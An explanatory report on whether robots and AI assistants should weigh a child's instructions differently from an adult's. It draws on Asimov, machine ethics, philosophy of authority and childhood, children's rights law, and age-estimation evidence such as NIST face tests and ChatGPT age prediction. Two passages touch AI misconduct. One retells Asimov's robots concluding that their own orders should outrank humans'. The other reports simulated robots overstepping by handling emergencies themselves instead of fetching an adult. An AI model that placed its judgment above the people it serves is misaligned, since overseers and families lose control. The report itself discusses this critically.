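# Whether a robot can be designed to treat a child's instructions differently from an adult's

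## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Makers of robots, voice assistants, toys and chatbots now face the problem of whether a machine that follows instructions should follow a child's in the same way as an adult's. Isaac Asimov wrote about this problem in his short story "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). In the story, a company called U.S. Robots has so far placed its robots only in space, where most of the people around them are highly trained scientists and engineers. The company wants to bring them to Earth, where anyone might give them an order, so its director of research designs a new series, nicknamed George, which starts out obeying everyone and should gradually learn to tell responsible orders from whimsical ones. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read Asimov's fiction as a set of engineering thought experiments, and he quotes the question behind this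 one: "Must a robot follow the orders of a child". Asimov asks the same about an idiot, a criminal, and a decent, intelligent man who does not know what his order will lead to.

The trouble starts with the second of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated formally in the 1942 story "Runaround", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. A robot "must obey orders given it by human beings", except where obeying would break the First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. (The Third Law, on self-preservation, ranks below both.)

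Under Asimov's Second Law, a robot must obey a child's orders as it would an adult's. If a four-year-old tells it to pour milk into a piano, it must do so, because she is human and nobody will get hurt. The First Law rules out orders that would injure somebody, but on a broad reading it also rules out nearly everything a four-year-old wants to do, since even climbing stairs or eating grapes carries some risk. Clarke notes that robots under these laws would be of limited use in a nursery, because disciplining a child may count as harming her.

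Leaving small children out of "human beings" would make things worse. The First Law uses the same words, so a robot that no longer had to obey the four-year-old would no longer have to protect her either. The people a robot obeys and the people it protects need separate definitions, and the Three Laws have only one. Asimov later gave a narrower version of the duty to obey. In a recording that the robotics researcher Bartneck plays on his podcast in *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), Asimov limits the duty to orders "given by qualified personnel". That would protect the piano, but it doesn't specify who is qualified to give which orders.

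In this report, an *assistant* is any machine that acts on spoken or written instructions, and a *robot* is an assistant with a body. A *child* is someone under 13, a *teen* is 13 to 17, and a *minor* is anyone under 18, though some laws and studies use different ages.

### Two ways to build the difference in

Machine ethics is the field that deals with such problems. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the work of putting ethical principles into machines so that they act soundly, and distinguishes it from computer ethics, which is mainly about how people deal with machines. Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in 1987, explicitly with Asimov's laws in mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the field's first publications to the early 2000s.

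One of those early writers was the philosopher James Moor, whose classification is still the usual starting point. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a magazine version from 2009, sorts machines by how large a part ethics plays in their operation. An ethical-impact agent merely has morally significant effects, as a watch does when it helps its owner arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent has safe behaviour that its makers worked out beforehand and built in: a cash machine checks the balance and caps the day's withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent takes in the facts of many different situations, applies general principles to them and works out what to do when the principles conflict. Moor puts Asimov's robots in this class because they consult their laws before they act. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentions and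 free will, and Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

Designers can't build full agents, and they get an ethical-impact agent if they give the matter no thought. That leaves the implicit and explicit kinds, and each suggests a way to treat children differently.

If the maker builds the caution in, the account determines which mode the machine uses. The maker decides in advance what a child may have, and the machine applies those rules to every request from a child's account. On a television with a child's profile, for example, horror films don't appear on the menu, whoever is holding the remote. An assistant's *under-18 mode* similarly applies different rules to accounts the maker believes belong to minors. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT users under 18 are a current example.

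The other design has the robot judge each request by the circumstances as well as the child's age. For example, a child might ask a home robot for scissors. If she has coloured paper and glue in front of her, the robot brings the round-ended pair, but if she has the cat in front of her, it asks what the scissors are for or goes to find her father.

Engineers who work on refusal make nearly the same distinction. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe a machine that always refuses certain commands, which its maker specifies in advance by context, type of task or type of user. Their example is a machine that refuses requests from anyone named Michael. This design is simple to build and makes refusals easier to justify and override, but they call it "not very robust". Their alternative is a machine that reasons about a command when something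 in the command gives it reason to. They add that a machine could learn from experience which commands to reason about, though this amounts to a machine writing its own fixed list.

The second design depends on whether a machine can judge well enough. In 2009 Moor thought sophisticated explicit agents still belonged to science fiction, but a simple one already existed. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe programming a humanoid robot, Nao, to remind patients to take their medicine. The robot weighs its duties to secure the medicine's benefit, prevent the harm of missing it, and respect the patient's choice. The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which people had already settled the right answer, and the program extracted a principle from them. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal when accepting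 it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. The demonstration assumes, as the Andersons mention in a parenthesis, that the patient is "adult and competent". For a six-year-old, the duty to respect the patient's choice has a different weight, which the principle doesn't specify.

Current language models handle a far wider range of situations than a medicine reminder does. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman (2025) gave five classic moral dilemmas to models from eight companies. Their judgements broadly agreed, and all stressed minimising harm, fairness and context. He also warns that models may describe themselves in flattering terms, and a good answer to a written dilemma is weak evidence of what an assistant will do when a child is nagging it. At least one company, Anthropic, says openly that it is aiming for judgement.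 *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, in which the company says it cares less about Claude's "ethical theorizing" than about its "ethical practice" in a specific context.

Rules that depend on who a person is seem easier for a robot to follow correctly, provided it can identify the person. In *LUDIUS*, a test of language models that control a simulated household robot, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models house rules such as serving elders before children, and then reversed the rules. Of the 57 attempts that succeeded under the original rules, 56 also succeeded under the reversed ones. So a model can follow a stated rule about age even when it conflicts with ordinary manners. But the simulator gave the robot the speaker's identity, which a robot in a real home wouldn't automatically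 have.

A maker can use both designs, with a child's mode that rules some things out and the robot's judgement for the rest. If the robot is mistaken about who is using an account, the mode will be wrong for every request that person makes, while errors of judgement affect one request at a time but are harder to predict.

### A seven-year-old at the front door

Suppose a seven-year-old asks the home robot to unlock the front door. The objection that she's only seven combines at least four separate questions.

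The first is about *authority*, the standing to give an instruction that another has reason to follow because of who gave it. If the house is on fire, the robot should open the door because of the fire, which would be a reason even if nobody had spoken. She has authority over the lock if, in this house, her instruction is itself a reason to open the door. Her parents may have told the robot to let her out at a quarter past eight on school days, in which case she has authority over the lock then and perhaps none at midnight.

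*Competence* is the ability to understand a particular decision, weigh its consequences and choose. It varies with the decision as well as with age. A girl may be able to decide to fetch her bicycle from the drive before it rains, but not to judge whether a man at the door is really a plumber. A robot that considers only her age will treat her as competent in both cases or in neither.

The girl might understand exactly what unlocking a door does and still be in danger because someone outside told her to do it. This is an example of *vulnerability*, a greater than usual chance of being harmed, misled or pressured. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), a focus group participant remarked that "Children want to please adults" and look for the answer the adult expects. An adult speaking through the letterbox can exploit that. The robot then needs to know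 where the request came from, which a test of the girl's understanding wouldn't reveal.

*Consent* is permission that is morally or legally sufficient. *Assent* is a child's agreement where someone else's consent is also needed. If a neighbour has come to take the girl to the park and she is delighted to go, the robot has her assent but still needs a parent's consent. Less obviously, consent also matters because the robot itself may record what she says and pass it on. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) warns that children may tell a robot secrets they would keep from adults, without realising that the robot is revealing them to other people. If she doesn't understand this, her agreement to being recorded counts for little as permission.

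Consent also affects who may overrule a refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues would generally let a user override a machine that refuses for the user's own safety, as long as the user shows authorisation and accepts liability for the result. That seems right for their example, a surgeon who judges a risky approach necessary. It can't apply in the hall, because a seven-year-old can't take on liability even if she taps "I accept", and the refusal exists to protect her.

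The answers to these questions can differ for adults too. A visiting aunt is able to work a lock but may have no authority over this one. A grandfather with dementia may own the house, and so have the right to give orders about its door, but no longer be able to judge whether he should go out at night. A sixteen-year-old girl may understand the decision as well as her mother does and still be grounded. Age is a rough proxy for all four, which is a point against any design that uses only age.

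Asimov's ending shows what happens when authority depends only on competence. In a line that Clarke quotes, the Georges decide that a robot must obey a person who is "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order, regardless of outward shape. A four-year-old clearly fails this test. But the Georges then notice that they are as rational, principled and well informed as anyone on the planet and differ from people only in their bodies, so they conclude that their own orders should come before those of ordinary humans. If better judgment were enough to confer authority, a tired parent would lose it to any machine that reasoned more clearly. As Moor points out, a robot may be competent to choose a person's next meal, but she may justifiably prefer to choose it herself.

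### More than refusal

Treating a child's instruction differently from an adult's sometimes means obeying it less. It can also mean giving more help, explaining more or taking more care over the surroundings, and a robot that only refuses will get some of these cases badly wrong.

In a scene from Kim and colleagues, Walter, one of the people in the simulated home, tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine. Lily, a young child, thinks it is juice and asks for some. To pass the test, the robot has to move the cup away, because politely declining would leave it within her reach. In one sample run, the robot explains that the drink is wine, and Lily asks for water instead. In another, it puts the cup away and offers her fruit, and she protests. With a competent adult, the explanation would normally be enough, and moving the cup would be a little insulting.

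The scene is one of 100 safety episodes, which also cover hazards to adults. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 86 per cent of them, GPT-6 Astra passed 78 per cent, and the much older GPT-4o passed 22 per cent. The most common failure, ahead of over-obedience, was trying to handle an emergency that was beyond the robot instead of fetching a responsible adult who was at home. When a child asks for something, the right response is often to fetch the adult, which is neither obeying nor refusing. The scenes are scripted and the residents are simulated, so the percentages don't measure accident rates in real kitchens.

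Giving a child more latitude can also be right. Participants in *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* wanted children to take the initiative with a robot, with adult support where a child needs it. One liked the idea that "the child gets to decide over the robot", because it shows how comfortable the child is with making decisions, including some that an adult would not normally hand over. Choosing the next game is a decision of that kind, and a robot that asked a parent to make it would be tiresome and teach the child nothing.

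At least one instruction should probably count in full from anyone. If a four-year-old tells a robot to stop hugging her, it should stop. She needs no special authority to tell it that, and she hardly needs to understand the consequences, because letting go of her rarely does any harm. Unlocking a door is different because it opens the house to whoever is outside. A designer could reasonably start by asking whether each instruction limits what the robot does to the child or extends what the child can do through the robot.

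## Why a child's instruction might carry different authority

A four-year-old needs no authority to make a robot let go of her, but a seven-year-old does need some to have it unlock the front door. There are three common grounds for giving the seven-year-old's instruction less weight than her mother's: she has no standing to give the order, she isn't competent to make the decision, or the order could harm the adult she will become. The distinction matters because a parent can give her standing by agreeing, but that doesn't make her any better at judging strangers, and there are some harms to her future that no parent has the right to permit.

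### Standing to give an order

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that one person is justified in submitting to another's authority only if that authority serves her, a view he calls the service conception. A mountain guide has authority over climbers on a glacier because they already have reason to avoid the crevasses, and they will do that better by following her than by choosing their own route. Once she tells them to go left, her order replaces their own judgment about which way to go. Raz adds that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself, so a matchmaker with an excellent record doesn't have authority over whom anyone marries.

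Raz's account suits parents and small children well. A three-year-old already has reason to avoid being hit by a bus, and taking her father's hand when he tells her to is the best way she has of acting on it. The account is harder to apply to a robot. Nothing goes well or badly for the robot, so it has no reasons of its own that an order could help it act on. The reasons in Raz's account don't have to be selfish, but even the reason not to hurt people belongs to the robot's makers and owners, who build it to act on that reason for them. Taken strictly, the account therefore implies that neither a child nor an adult has authority over a robot, and that telling it to unlock a door is using a tool, just as turning a key is.

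The difference between the mother's instruction and her daughter's must then lie in what each of them is allowed to do to the door. A designer could check an instruction by asking whether the person giving it would be allowed to do the same thing without the robot. A girl who is allowed to take an apple from the bowl may send a robot for one, but if she isn't allowed to spend her father's money, she may not have a smart speaker spend it for her. This check needs one correction, because parents often rely on a child's size instead of a rule. They put medicines on the top shelf and never explicitly forbid them. A robot that can reach the shelf has to work out what the parents would have forbidden if their daughter could reach it too.

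One can also apply Raz's test to the people the robot works for, who do have reasons to prefer one outcome to another. The test is then whether the robot will act on those reasons better by taking this speaker's word on this subject. By that standard, a child has more authority than one might expect. She is the best judge of which knee hurts, whether the bath is too hot and which of two identical toy rabbits she sleeps with. Her word should outweigh her father's on the rabbit, but it should count for nothing on the dose of a medicine.

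Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose a neighbour, a retired children's nurse, knows better than the parents when their son should go to bed. A robot that took her orders would put him to bed at a better time, but she still has no right to give it orders. Darwall instead ties authority to accountability, arguing that someone who has authority over other people can hold them to account for disregarding it.

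A robot can't be held responsible in the way a person can, but people can be held responsible for what they tell it to do. A father who tells a robot to pour milk into a piano will have to explain himself, while his four-year-old would not be held responsible for the same instruction, or not fully. Whoever would have to pay for the piano has a fair claim to a say before the robot acts. If this is right, a child's instructions carry less authority because she is less responsible for them, and they should gain authority as people begin to hold her responsible for more.

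### Choosing well and choosing for oneself

Tamar Schapiro's *What is a child?* (1999) asks what could justify treating someone like a child, which she describes as treating her "as if her life is not quite her own to lead". She looks for a justification other than the familiar one that children make bad decisions, and her answer draws on Kant. According to *what is a child*, a summary from PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, "child" is a status a person has for as long as she lacks the independence to govern herself by reflective choice. Schapiro compares childhood with Kant's state of nature, in which people have no common government. They can hold on to things, but nobody has the authority to settle who rightfully owns them. Similarly, a small child has many wishes but no settled way of deciding which of them she stands by.

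Schapiro returned to the question in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), which separates two claims that people tend to confuse: that children can't make good choices, and that they can't yet make choices of their own, good or bad. She argues that bad choices alone could never justify adult authority. An injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment, a blind adult may turn down a guide dog, and an adult who can't read may decline lessons. These adults keep the right to choose despite their poor judgement, so if a child doesn't have that right, there must be some further difference between her and them.

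Schapiro illustrates the possible difference with a severely depressed friend who decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. It may be right to get her into the car on a pretext and drive her somewhere that lifts her mood, because the depression has taken over her decisions and she is no longer herself. Schapiro suggests that a small child is not yet herself, since impulse still governs much of what she says and does, so stopping her doesn't violate her in the way it would violate an adult.

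Until that changes, a child's voice is "consultative" rather than "authoritative", meaning that an adult has to approve what the child proposes. Schapiro's example is a father who asks his two-year-old which pyjamas she would like. If she picks thin ones on a cold night, he will try to persuade her first but is ready to insist if that fails. If he tried to force different pyjamas on his wife, she would object that he was treating her like a child. A robot does the same as the father when it offers a child a choice of snacks but leaves biscuits off the list.

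The argument is convincing for a two-year-old and much less so for a twelve-year-old. A girl might give up meat at nine, keep to it in a family that eats meat every day, and be able to explain why. She has stepped back from an impulse and acted on a principle instead, which is roughly what Schapiro means by governing oneself. In 1999 Schapiro could allow for such a child, because she thought then that children acquire authority over one area of life after another. In 2003 she argued instead that adults have authority over children generally, and that how well a particular child would choose affects only how much freedom adults should give her. The earlier view fits the girl better, and it would be more useful to a designer, who has to decide how a robot should handle particular requests.

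Neither version gives the robot any authority. Schapiro thinks adults may govern children only in the children's interest and in a way that helps them eventually govern themselves, and that only people who already govern themselves can do this. So a robot that refuses a child has to be acting for some adult. It can still follow her advice to adults, which is to present restrictions as principles that a free person could adopt, even when the child can't yet follow the reasoning. For example, the robot could say "The door stays locked until a grown-up is awake" instead of just "no."

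### Calm decisions and heated ones

Knowing how well people of a given age make decisions helps in choosing which decisions to leave to them. The widest comparison across countries here is *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019), which reports tests of more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States.

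Each person received two scores. The score for cognitive capacity came from tests of memory and verbal fluency, such as repeating a string of digits backwards or producing as many words as possible in a minute. Psychologists associate this capacity with "cold" cognition, which people use when they have time to think. The score for psychosocial maturity came from four measures of restraint: a questionnaire about resisting friends' influence, choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, a gambling game in which players must learn to avoid the losing decks of cards, and a puzzle that recorded how long people waited before their first move. This score represents "hot" cognition, which people use when they are excited or under pressure.

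Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and changed little after that. Psychosocial maturity rose steadily across the whole age range and reached adult levels only after 18. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes an earlier study of more than 900 people that found the same gap. The countries differed more in psychosocial maturity than in cognitive capacity. Psychosocial maturity levelled off in the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant relation to age in Jordan and Kenya.

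Researchers in the study tested people one at a time, at home or at school, and used tests of restraint to infer how they would manage under pressure. Nobody had to make a real decision in those conditions. The youngest participants were ten, so the results don't apply to a four-year-old.

Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal age boundaries instead of one. The lower, at about 16, would apply to decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and the higher, at 18 or later, to decisions in which immaturity is likely to distort judgement.

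The same instruction from the same child can be a calm decision or a heated one. A sixteen-year-old who dictates her resignation from a football team may have spent a month deciding, or she may be furious that the coach dropped her ten minutes ago. An assistant that knew only her age would treat the two cases alike. It could do better by offering to hold the message until morning, so that she has a chance to decide calmly. Plenty of adults would benefit from that offer too, but a parent could reasonably make the delay compulsory for a ten-year-old.

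### The adult she will become

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", and the bioethicist Dena Davis later developed the idea. As Darby (2013) explains in *The child's right to an open future*, children have "rights in trust", which adults must preserve until the children can exercise them. In Feinberg's example, a baby can't walk, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to walk down the street. Similarly, a five-year-old can't yet use her right to choose an occupation or a religion, but adults can act now in ways that deny her that choice later.

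Under this principle, Darby writes, parents may raise their children by their own values but may not harm them physically or mentally, through action or inaction. He argues that circumcising a boy without a medical reason violates the right. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, discusses another case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, to train in farming and other practical work. A child who leaves school then can easily become a farmer but will find it very hard to become a doctor. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the court should have found out what the children wanted.

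A home robot would face smaller versions of the case. A father might tell it never to answer his daughter's questions about other religions. He owns the robot and understands what he is asking, so he has both standing and competence, but his order would deny her knowledge she will need later. The principle also limits what the daughter can order. If at eight she tells the robot to publish her diary under her full name, it should refuse, even if she understands what publishing means and her father agrees. She would still have to live with the result at twenty-five, and nobody can yet ask her what she will want then.

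Adults also have futures, yet a man of forty may publish his diary even if he might regret it at fifty. Feinberg's argument for keeping a child's future open therefore needs something like Schapiro's to explain the difference. The man's choice is fully his own, so he is responsible if he regrets it. Openness is also difficult to measure because every upbringing closes off some options. Four hours of violin practice a day make a career in gymnastics unlikely, while no practice at all rules out becoming a soloist.

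Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right to an open future. He says the sound claims made in its name follow from the child's interests or from other, undisputed rights. A designer could accept this and change very little, since a child's interests are also a reason to be careful with orders she can't reverse later. An assistant would then need more care when a six-year-old asks it to delete her grandmother's last voice messages than when she asks for an orange bedroom wall, because the wall can be repainted but the messages can't be recovered.

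### The case for children's liberation

Some writers reject most of this. In *Escape from Childhood* (1974), the American teacher John Holt argued that adult rights and responsibilities should be available to young people of any age who want them, including the rights to vote, work for money, travel and choose a guardian other than their parents. Even Robert Noggle, who looks for a justification of parental authority in *Special Agents*, admits that the relationship would count as oppression if imposed on adults.

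Howard Cohen's *Equal Rights for Children* (1980), which Schapiro discusses at length, makes the case that is hardest to dismiss. Cohen accepts that children make worse decisions than adults but denies that this gives anyone else the right to decide for them. Adults facing a complicated lawsuit hire a lawyer, who advises them but doesn't take over. Cohen would let children rely on similar agents from a very young age, and nobody could force the agent's help on them. In 1980 this would have required a great many patient professionals, but a chatbot could now attempt the job. A machine that followed Cohen's view would explain to a nine-year-old what her order would lead to and then carry it out.

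An age cutoff is also easy to criticize, because nobody is wiser on the day she turns 18 than she was the day before. Liberationists can cite Icenogle and colleagues, who found that the age trend accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity. With a link that weak, if one picked two of the participants at random, the older would show more restraint only about three times in five. Many teenagers must therefore have more self-control than many adults, yet no one suggests that a robot should get someone else's permission before it unlocks a door for a reckless adult.

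The liberationists are most persuasive about children whose parents harm them. A girl whose father hits her needs an assistant that will help her reach a helpline without asking him first.

Schapiro's answer to Cohen is that a small child, unlike a lawyer's client, doesn't yet have a fully formed will for an adviser to serve. A two-year-old who screams at the idea of bed at eight may be asleep on the floor ten minutes later, so her protest gives an adviser little to act on. Cohen's scheme would also make the adviser very powerful. A nine-year-old has little chance of noticing that a chatbot's advice suits the company that built it, and if she does whatever it recommends, its advice in effect determines her decisions.

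An age cutoff can be sensible overall but arbitrary at the edge, as a speed limit is. Schapiro makes the related point that adults have to justify the general practice of authority over children, not each use of it. The alternative is to test everyone, but Southern states in the US used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. With an age cutoff, everyone eventually qualifies, and officials can't grade people unfairly.

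Age also tracks some abilities fairly well during the school years. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 young people aged 11 to 18 and estimated their ages from tests of self-control, risk-taking and emotional processing. The estimates came within about ten months of their real ages. This fit is closer than the one Icenogle and colleagues found, as would be expected when tests are combined in order to predict age. But boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than peers of the same age, so a machine that treated a deep voice as a sign of good judgement would wrongly rank those boys above their peers.

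The law uses age limits partly because assessing each person separately would cost too much. Machines weaken that argument, since an assistant that talks with a child every day could assess her at almost no cost. It could assess the adults in the house just as cheaply, and might then refuse to open the front door for a grandmother who did badly.

Defenders of parental authority should agree with the liberationists about the girl who needs the helpline, because Feinberg's principle and Schapiro's conditions both deny parents any authority to harm a child. It is consistent for a robot to refuse to let a seven-year-old open the front door at midnight but connect her to a helpline even when her father has told it not to.

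### Evolving capacities and the right to be heard

International law falls between Holt's position and strict paternalism. The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to everyone under 18, except where national law makes them adults sooner. Article 5 recognises the right and duty of parents to give direction and guidance "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The child exercises her rights herself with her parents' guidance, and they should direct her less as she becomes able to manage alone.

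The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, treats these capacities as something children learn as well as grow into. A twelve-year-old who has never been allowed to use the cooker won't be competent to use it, and she won't learn if a robot always cooks for her.

Article 12 gives every child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters that affect her, but not a veto. It sets no minimum age, and the Committee discourages governments from adding one. Adults must give the child's views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". This is close to Schapiro's consultative voice, except that the weight can grow until the child's view settles the matter. English law accepted this in the Gillick case for some under-16s who consent to their own medical treatment.

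The Convention binds governments, but a robot's designer could borrow its scheme. A robot that ignored every voice it classified as a child's would deny children a hearing, and applying the same rules to everyone from five to seventeen would make no allowance for their evolving capacities. If a girl tells the robot to give her baby brother his medicine, the right response depends on her age, how responsible she is and what her parents have arranged. A judge applying Article 12 can read a file and talk to the child, but a robot may have only the name on an account and a few seconds of speech to go on.

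## How a machine tells that it is dealing with a child

An account usually includes a date of birth that somebody typed in, which a machine can use to tell whether the user is a child. It can also rely on a parent to set up the account, or estimate the user's age from her voice, face or height, or from weeks of her behaviour. The term *age assurance* covers all these methods. They produce different kinds of results. A passport gives a date of birth, a face gives an estimated age that may be several years out, and a user's habits give only a probability that she is under 18.

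### Asking the user or her parents

The simplest method is to ask. A service takes a date of birth, or a tick in a box, and treats the answer as true. Most false answers overstate the user's age, because a child who wants a feature meant for adults has a reason to add years, while an adult rarely has an innocent reason to subtract them. A machine can therefore reasonably treat "I'm nine" as more reliable than "I'm nineteen". ChatGPT roughly follows this approach. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), users who give an age under 18 when they sign up get extra protections automatically, but a stated adult age is only one of several pieces of evidence. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that chatbot companies need age assurance that works for very large numbers of users, partly because some laws now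 require it.

A parent knows how old their child is, so an account the parent sets up starts with the right age and keeps it correct as the child grows. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI expected parental controls to be the most reliable way for families to guide ChatGPT until the company's age prediction system was ready. A parent links their account to their teen's through an email invitation, and the teen must be at least 13.

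This method fails if the parent enters a false birth date so that a ten-year-old can join. It also does nothing for children whose parents never set it up, including some who need it most. Even when the age is correct, the protections can fail. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a linked account and sent messages about self-harm that triggered no alert to the parent.

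### Voices

A voice assistant can estimate age from a few seconds of speech. Software measures the pitch of the voice and the resonances of the throat and mouth, which are higher in a small child because the throat and mouth are shorter. A model trained on recordings of people of known age then uses these measurements to estimate the speaker's age in years or to classify the speaker as a child or an adult.

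Judging age by voice works best for the youngest speakers. Small children typically speak at a pitch of around 250 to 300 hertz, women at around 200 and men at around 120. At puberty a boy's voice drops by about an octave and a girl's by much less, so a fourteen-year-old boy may sound like a man and a woman may sound like a teenager. No change in the voice marks the age of eighteen, so a voice is better evidence of whether a boy has been through puberty than of whether he is legally an adult.

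A single accuracy figure for a system that judges age from voice can be misleading. Suppose a test has 100 speakers, 90 of them either under ten or over thirty and the other ten between 15 and 20. A system that got the 90 right and guessed at random for the other ten would score about 95 per cent, but it would be useless for the people whose age is in doubt. A smart speaker in a living room will make further errors because it also picks up the voices of children on television.

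### Height, and a robot that ran from children

Brščić and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, built an early robot that changed its behaviour according to a crude sign of age. They had first sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, to patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone who blocked its path to step aside, and went the other way if they didn't. Children often blocked it on purpose, especially in groups with no adult around, and some went on to kick and punch it.

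The researchers built a statistical model of when such abuse occurs from their observations. It estimated the risk from how long people had been interacting with the robot, how many others were nearby, and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. The robot combined this estimate with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that it could leave before the abuse began. When the risk was high, it moved towards taller people or a busier area, where an adult might step in. In trials in a shopping centre, the robot was abused less when it used the model.

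A height of 1.4 metres is roughly that of an average ten-year-old. A robot with this cutoff will mistake most twelve-year-olds for adults and may mistake a woman in a wheelchair for a child. In the shopping centre these mistakes did little harm, because at worst the robot rolled towards somebody who didn't help or away from somebody harmless. The same cutoff would be dangerous in a robot that used it to decide who could have kitchen knives. The cutoff's big advantage is that the robot could use it without knowing anything else about the people around it.

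### Faces

The best public evidence on estimating age from faces comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that developers submit. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran the software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST keeps updating the report, and the figures here come from the August 2025 edition unless stated otherwise.

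Each algorithm estimates a person's age in years from one photograph. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by 2.2 years on average and the least accurate by 5.9. On one set of visa photographs, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Young children's ages are easier to estimate than adults' because their faces change so fast. Among visa applicants in Mexico, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by about four months for babies under one and by three and a half years for thirty-year-olds.

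An average error of two years hardly matters when telling a four-year-old from a forty-year-old, but it matters a great deal when the person is 17. Some shops that sell alcohol handle the same problem by asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. NIST tested the algorithms under a similar rule, in which a person passes only if the software estimates their age at 25 or more. The table gives the percentage of people of each real age who passed, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

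| Developer of the algorithm | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Yoti (third entry) | 1.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 24.2 |
| ROC (first entry) | 2.0 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 29.5 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 59.0 | 71.7 |

Regula's algorithm stops nearly 98 per cent of 17-year-olds, but it also stops 96 per cent of 18-year-olds, who are legally adults and would have to prove their age in some other way. The rule keeps minors out by treating almost everyone near the boundary as a minor. Facial analysis can distinguish a child from a middle-aged adult, but it can hardly distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

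Error rates vary with a child's sex and region of birth. One of Innovatrics' algorithms, among the more accurate overall, wrongly classified about 17 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, but almost none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Most of the algorithms made this error more often with girls than with boys.

The software can also make the same error about one person repeatedly. Hanaoka and colleagues ran it on 1,991 of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken daily since 2000, and the six algorithms in the first round overestimated his age in nearly all of them, typically by about five years. A girl who looks old for her age would pass as an adult every day, so repeating the check would help very little. But when one of the NIST researchers filmed himself for a minute, the estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and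 they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

A home robot would usually have worse pictures than a passport office. The border photographs came from a webcam, with lower contrast and more heads turned to the side, and many of the algorithms made larger errors on them. The average error of Incode's first entry, for example, was 3.0 years on the office photographs and 4.5 on the border ones. NIST tested still images of people who weren't trying to fool the software, so its figures don't cover deliberate deception.

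The boundary at 13 also matters, because a service may accept teens but not children. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports NIST's October 2024 results for ages 13 to 16, in which Yoti's newest algorithm had the lowest average error, at 1.88 years. It correctly placed 57 per cent of these teens in that age group and wrongly placed 8.3 per cent of 8- to 12-year-olds there. Average errors and the gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest entries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the results of 15 May 2026, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongly passing people under the age-25 rule, at 1.7 per cent with a margin of one percentage point. Biometric Update doesn't give the ages behind that rate, so it can't be compared directly with the table.

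### How ChatGPT predicts age

A text chatbot normally has no face or voice to work from, but it has a record of what the user types and when. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) describes a system Google has tested that estimates whether a user is under 18 from her searches, the videos she watches on YouTube and the age of her account. J, who advises companies on youth safety, points out that most platforms can also use other checks, such as app stores and credit cards. ChatGPT has few of these, so it has to rely first on prediction.

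In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account probably belongs to someone under 18. A model makes the estimate by combining signals from the account. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics the user talks about, the times of day she is active, how she uses the account and how long it has existed. The company's January post also lists the age she gave.

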